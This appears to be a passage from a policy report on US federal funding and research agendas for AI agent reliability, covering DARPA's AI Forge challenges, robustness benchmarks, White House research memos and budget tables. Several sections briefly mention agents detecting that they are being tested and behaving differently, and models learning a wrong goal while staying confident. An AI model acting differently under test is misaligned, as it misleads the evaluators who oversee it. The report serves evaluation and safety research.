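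DARPA therefore also wants tools that monitor agents continuously and keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Such records would also help with reliability in the narrow sense, because they could show how many steps and tool calls an agent completed between failures. Pan and colleagues found that this field data was missing.

Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to work on this problem, since their customers' long tasks fail too. DARPA claims that industry neglects the challenges on its list. That is easier to believe about other challenges there, such as keeping information from leaking between classification levels.

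### Predicting performance in the field

A second challenge is to build tests whose results predict how an agent will perform in real use. DARPA says that today's fixed benchmarks do not predict this, and that capable agents may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. It wants testers to deliberately disturb the agent's surroundings, and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance.

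Testers can find rare failures with far fewer tests if they cause the disturbances themselves. Suppose the order database goes down during one claim in 1,000, and in 20% of those cases the agent pays without checking. That causes one wrong payment in 5,000 claims. Testers would need to run about 15,000 ordinary claims for a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once, but only 14 if they switched the database off first.

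To turn the result into a failure rate, they multiply the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{wrong payment}) = P(\text{outage}) \times P(\text{wrong payment} \mid \text{outage})$$

The shop can look up how often its database goes down, but predicting how often an enemy will jam a drone's radio is much harder. The method also covers only disturbances that someone thought of. If the agent recognises the staged outage as a test and becomes more careful, the estimate will be too low.

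Researchers can find out whether a test predicts performance only by comparing its predictions with what happens later. If a test predicts that the agent will get 0.5% of claims wrong, the shop should see about ten mistakes in its next 2,000 claims. Thirty mistakes would be strong evidence against the test. Ten would support it for that agent and shop, but researchers would need many such comparisons before trusting it elsewhere.

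AI Forge could have an advantage here, because its sponsors include the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, which may have field records that universities lack. But the work has to qualify as fundamental research, and military records are often secret. The timetable is also tight, since a team that spends eight months building a test has four left to check its predictions.

### Knowing when to ask

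DARPA also wants models that detect the limits of their competence and pause for human input when the stakes are high. It wants this ability built into the model because it considers the usual external safeguards brittle.

A simple version of the decision weighs the cost of a mistake, $L$, against the cost of asking, $c$. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, it should ask when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

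If a wrong refund costs the shop $100 and a staff member's check costs $5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If a mistake could kill people, $L$ is so large that the agent should ask almost every time. But DARPA also expects military AI to act faster than people can supervise it. The delay from asking is then very harmful too, and using the formula requires somebody to put a value on both the harm from a mistake and the harm from the delay.

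The agent also has to estimate $p$, and the Princeton tests showed that most models' confidence is a poor guide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the staff can check 100. If the agent's confidence contains no information, they will catch about five of the 50, the same as if they picked claims at random.

Better confidence estimates might still miss what DARPA calls failures of intent. These occur when developers specify the wrong goal, or when a model learns a goal that happened to work in training and fails elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to approve refunds for polite customers because honest customers in its training data were usually polite. It may then have high confidence that it is doing its job. The developer needs the agent to be uncertain about its goal, which is much harder to measure than uncertainty about whether an answer is correct.

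### A credible measure of robustness

One of the adversarial robustness challenges is on benchmarks. DARPA wants common measures of how well systems withstand attackers who adapt, with results sound enough for officials to use when certifying systems. Its GARD programme had already produced shared testing tools, but years of failed defences had shown that good scores can be misleading.

A useful score has to state how much effort the attacker made. Suppose each attempt to trick the refund agent has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

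$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a system resists 99% of individual attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.9% after 1,000. DARPA expects AI attackers to make thousands of attempts per second, so such a system could fail almost immediately.

To keep the chance of a break-in below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the agent must fall for no more than about one attempt in 20,000. By the rule for failure-free testing, demonstrating that rate takes about 60,000 attacks without a success. The result applies only to attackers who keep drawing from the same set of tricks. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often, and one who keeps trying variations on a bad idea will succeed less often.

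Officials also want repeatable tests, which conflicts with testing against attackers who adapt. A fixed set of attacks tests every system the same way, but developers can then train their systems to pass it. Skilled human attackers can invent new attacks for each system, but then two systems' scores may differ only because one team of attackers happened to do better. A reasonable compromise is to fix the attackers' knowledge, time and number of attempts, and let their methods vary.

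### Checking work that people can't judge

AI systems have begun to produce scientific results that few people are qualified to check. DARPA asks how to tell whether such results are correct. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but there is no such checker for a proposed drug or an explanation of an experiment, and it may take years to find out whether these are right. DARPA suggests combining the judgements of experts and AI systems, and testing those judges as well.

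Software inspectors have an old method that could help with part of this. Suppose two AI judges examine the same set of research papers. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first judge found 12 of the second judge's 20 errors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, there are about 50 in total. The two judges found 38 different errors between them, so there are about 12 that neither judge found.

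The calculation assumes that the judges miss errors independently. Two judges built on similar models will probably overlook the same ones, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. Their lists would then overlap more than the calculation assumes, so it would underestimate how many errors remain. Adding a human expert as a third judge would help, but only with errors that the expert can recognise.

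### A second agenda before the first awards

DARPA had closed the first round of applications by late August 2026, according to the DARPA forum's website. At that time GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In October, DARPA's programme page still described the forum in the future tense, although universities had been applying through it for months.

The forum's website showed no awards in late November either, but it had an agenda for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. The page still listed a new schedule as due on 23 October.

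The page uses the new name of NIST's Center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Since 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone looking for official documents has to search for both terms.

The second agenda is closer to reliability engineering than the first. Its interpretability challenges are now to detect failures early enough to act and to establish what caused them. One assurance challenge is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change, much like the "continual assurance" that DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme pursued from 2017. The other concerns scientific results that exceed human expertise, which the first agenda placed under interpretability. Robustness benchmarks no longer have their own heading.

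Frequent revision keeps the programme current, and one-year projects reduce the risk that new models will make the research obsolete before it is finished. But DARPA rewrote the questions before the public had seen any answers to the first set, so the new agenda can hardly reflect what the projects found. Universities also have to plan more than six months ahead. A doctoral student needs several years of funding, and few professors will set up a laboratory to study a question that DARPA may drop in the next round.

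### Two memos on research priorities

Every year the White House sends agencies a memo on which research to favour when they prepare their budgets. The memo for fiscal year 2027, issued in September 2025, closely followed the Action Plan. Its priorities for basic AI research included the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, as well as adversarial robustness and security. The White House also asked for better ways to measure properties of AI systems such as reliability, accuracy and robustness. An NSF official could have cited that request to support funding a study of how often AI agents fail.

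In the next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the budget director, Russell Vought, set the priorities for fiscal year 2028. They dropped interpretability, controllability, steerability and adversarial robustness, and no longer asked for research on measuring the reliability of AI.

They are mainly interested in using AI for science. They asked agencies to support the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The priorities include AI models trained on scientific data, better datasets, and laboratories in which AI systems form hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

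Some reliability research could still fit the priorities that Kratsios and Vought set. For mathematics and computer science, these included uncertainty quantification, the mathematics of putting error bars on a prediction. They also said that mathematics makes verification possible, among other things, in fusion, manufacturing and space systems. And they made it a national mission to develop robots that operate reliably in the real world, which will require measuring how often robots fail.

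Agencies could also use the memo's general reasoning to justify reliability research. Kratsios and Vought wanted federal money to go to research with long-term, widely shared benefits that private companies can't easily capture, and to "pre-competitive" work that industry is unlikely to do. Kraprayoon and others had made almost the same case for funding reliability research. But Kratsios and Vought also warned against spending in areas of AI where private money is already plentiful, and a budget official could easily put model evaluation in that category. Without a named priority, each agency will have to make its own case to budget officials.

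The omission matters most for the automated laboratories. An AI system that runs its own experiments can build hundreds of later steps on one early mistake. The first AI Forge challenge above addresses this problem, and AI Forge's second agenda includes a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research. DARPA and NSF have therefore identified the problem, but the White House didn't ask anyone to solve it in its memo on speeding up science.

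Kratsios and Vought supported Kraprayoon's ideas about how to fund research more than his choice of topics. They encouraged fast grants, with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month. They also favoured prizes, commitments to buy technology that doesn't exist yet, and grants of five years or more that agencies fund in full at the start. These longer grants would suit researchers who need to follow AI systems in use for several years, since AI Forge's one-year projects are too short for that.

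They also told agencies to study which kinds of funding work. Agencies should compare their grants with the unsolved problems in each field, and record what happens to both winners and applicants who narrowly missed out. This would allow a fairly good experiment, because if proposals just above and just below the cut-off were about equally promising, any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the money. Nobody has this kind of evidence for reliability research. Agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to say how they would follow this and the memo's other advice on funding practices.

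### What the budget tables contain

The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026. It presented the sum as a targeted investment in the Action Plan's priorities, but the same tables show that it was a large cut. Adding up the National Science and Technology Council figures for projects mainly about AI and for AI work under other headings gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

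| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 | −3% |
| All agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

About $105 million of the 2025 total came from one-off supplements for AI. Without them, the cut would be about 31%. The request for all federal computing research also fell by a third, so the cut was not specific to AI.

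The council said the figures were lower because agencies are trying to save money. It also said that agencies usually spend more on high-priority subjects than the White House requests, so comparing a request with an earlier year's spending exaggerates the cut. The second reason is correct, but it can't account for most of a fall this large.

Congress rejected the largest cuts. In January 2026 it gave NSF about $8.75 billion for the year, compared with the $3.9 billion the White House had requested and the just over $9 billion NSF received in 2025. If AI research kept its share of NSF's budget, its funding fell by about 3% instead of 42%. If robustness and safety also still received 6% of AI funding, the share the Federation of American Scientists found in older grants, NSF spent roughly $50 million on them in 2026. Both assumptions could be wrong, especially the second, because the Federation's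 sample ended in 2022.

The tables have no separate line for reliability research. The council describes six areas of AI research, including one on secure and dependable systems and another on standards and evaluation, but gives no amounts for them. The largest agency on the list, the National Institutes of Health, reports more than three-quarters of its AI money under headings other than AI, mostly the management of large datasets. Much of the $2.8 billion therefore pays for medical research that uses AI.

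Two other headings in the tables come closer to the subject, and the White House wanted to cut both by more than the average. One covers machines that computers control over networks, such as power grids and medical devices, and includes "assured autonomy". The request for it fell by 64%, from $252 million to $92 million. The other, for software quality and productivity, fell by 47%, from $338 million to $178 million. Both include much work unrelated to AI, so these figures don't measure a cut in AI reliability research, but they do suggest that the White House was not trying to protect work on dependable software.

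NIST's Center has no budget line of its own either. Even with an exact figure, it would be hard to tell how much went to reliability research, because the Center's published evaluations cover security and misuse as well as performance.

Some groups, including the advocacy organisation ARI, want Congress to do more. ARI calls AI Forge a sign that the administration understands the need for assurance research and urges legislators to build on it. It argues that better assurance would let the government use AI in high-risk work, including finding weaknesses in American infrastructure before attackers do.

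Other federal money for reliability is spread across ordinary research grants. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a defence-funded project led by Rutgers that will receive $7.5 million over five years. The researchers want to combine machine learning, which handles messy data well, with explicit rules, which are easier to check. They will also study how several AI systems can share changing knowledge over slow connections without losing what they need to make sound decisions.

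That averages $1.5 million a year, the same as the cap on a first-round AI Forge project, but for five times as long. The team plans to test its software on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response. Whether the project counts as reliability research depends on what those tests measure. If the researchers report only that the new method gives more correct answers on average, they will have improved capability, not reliability, even though the university announced the project as work on more reliable AI.
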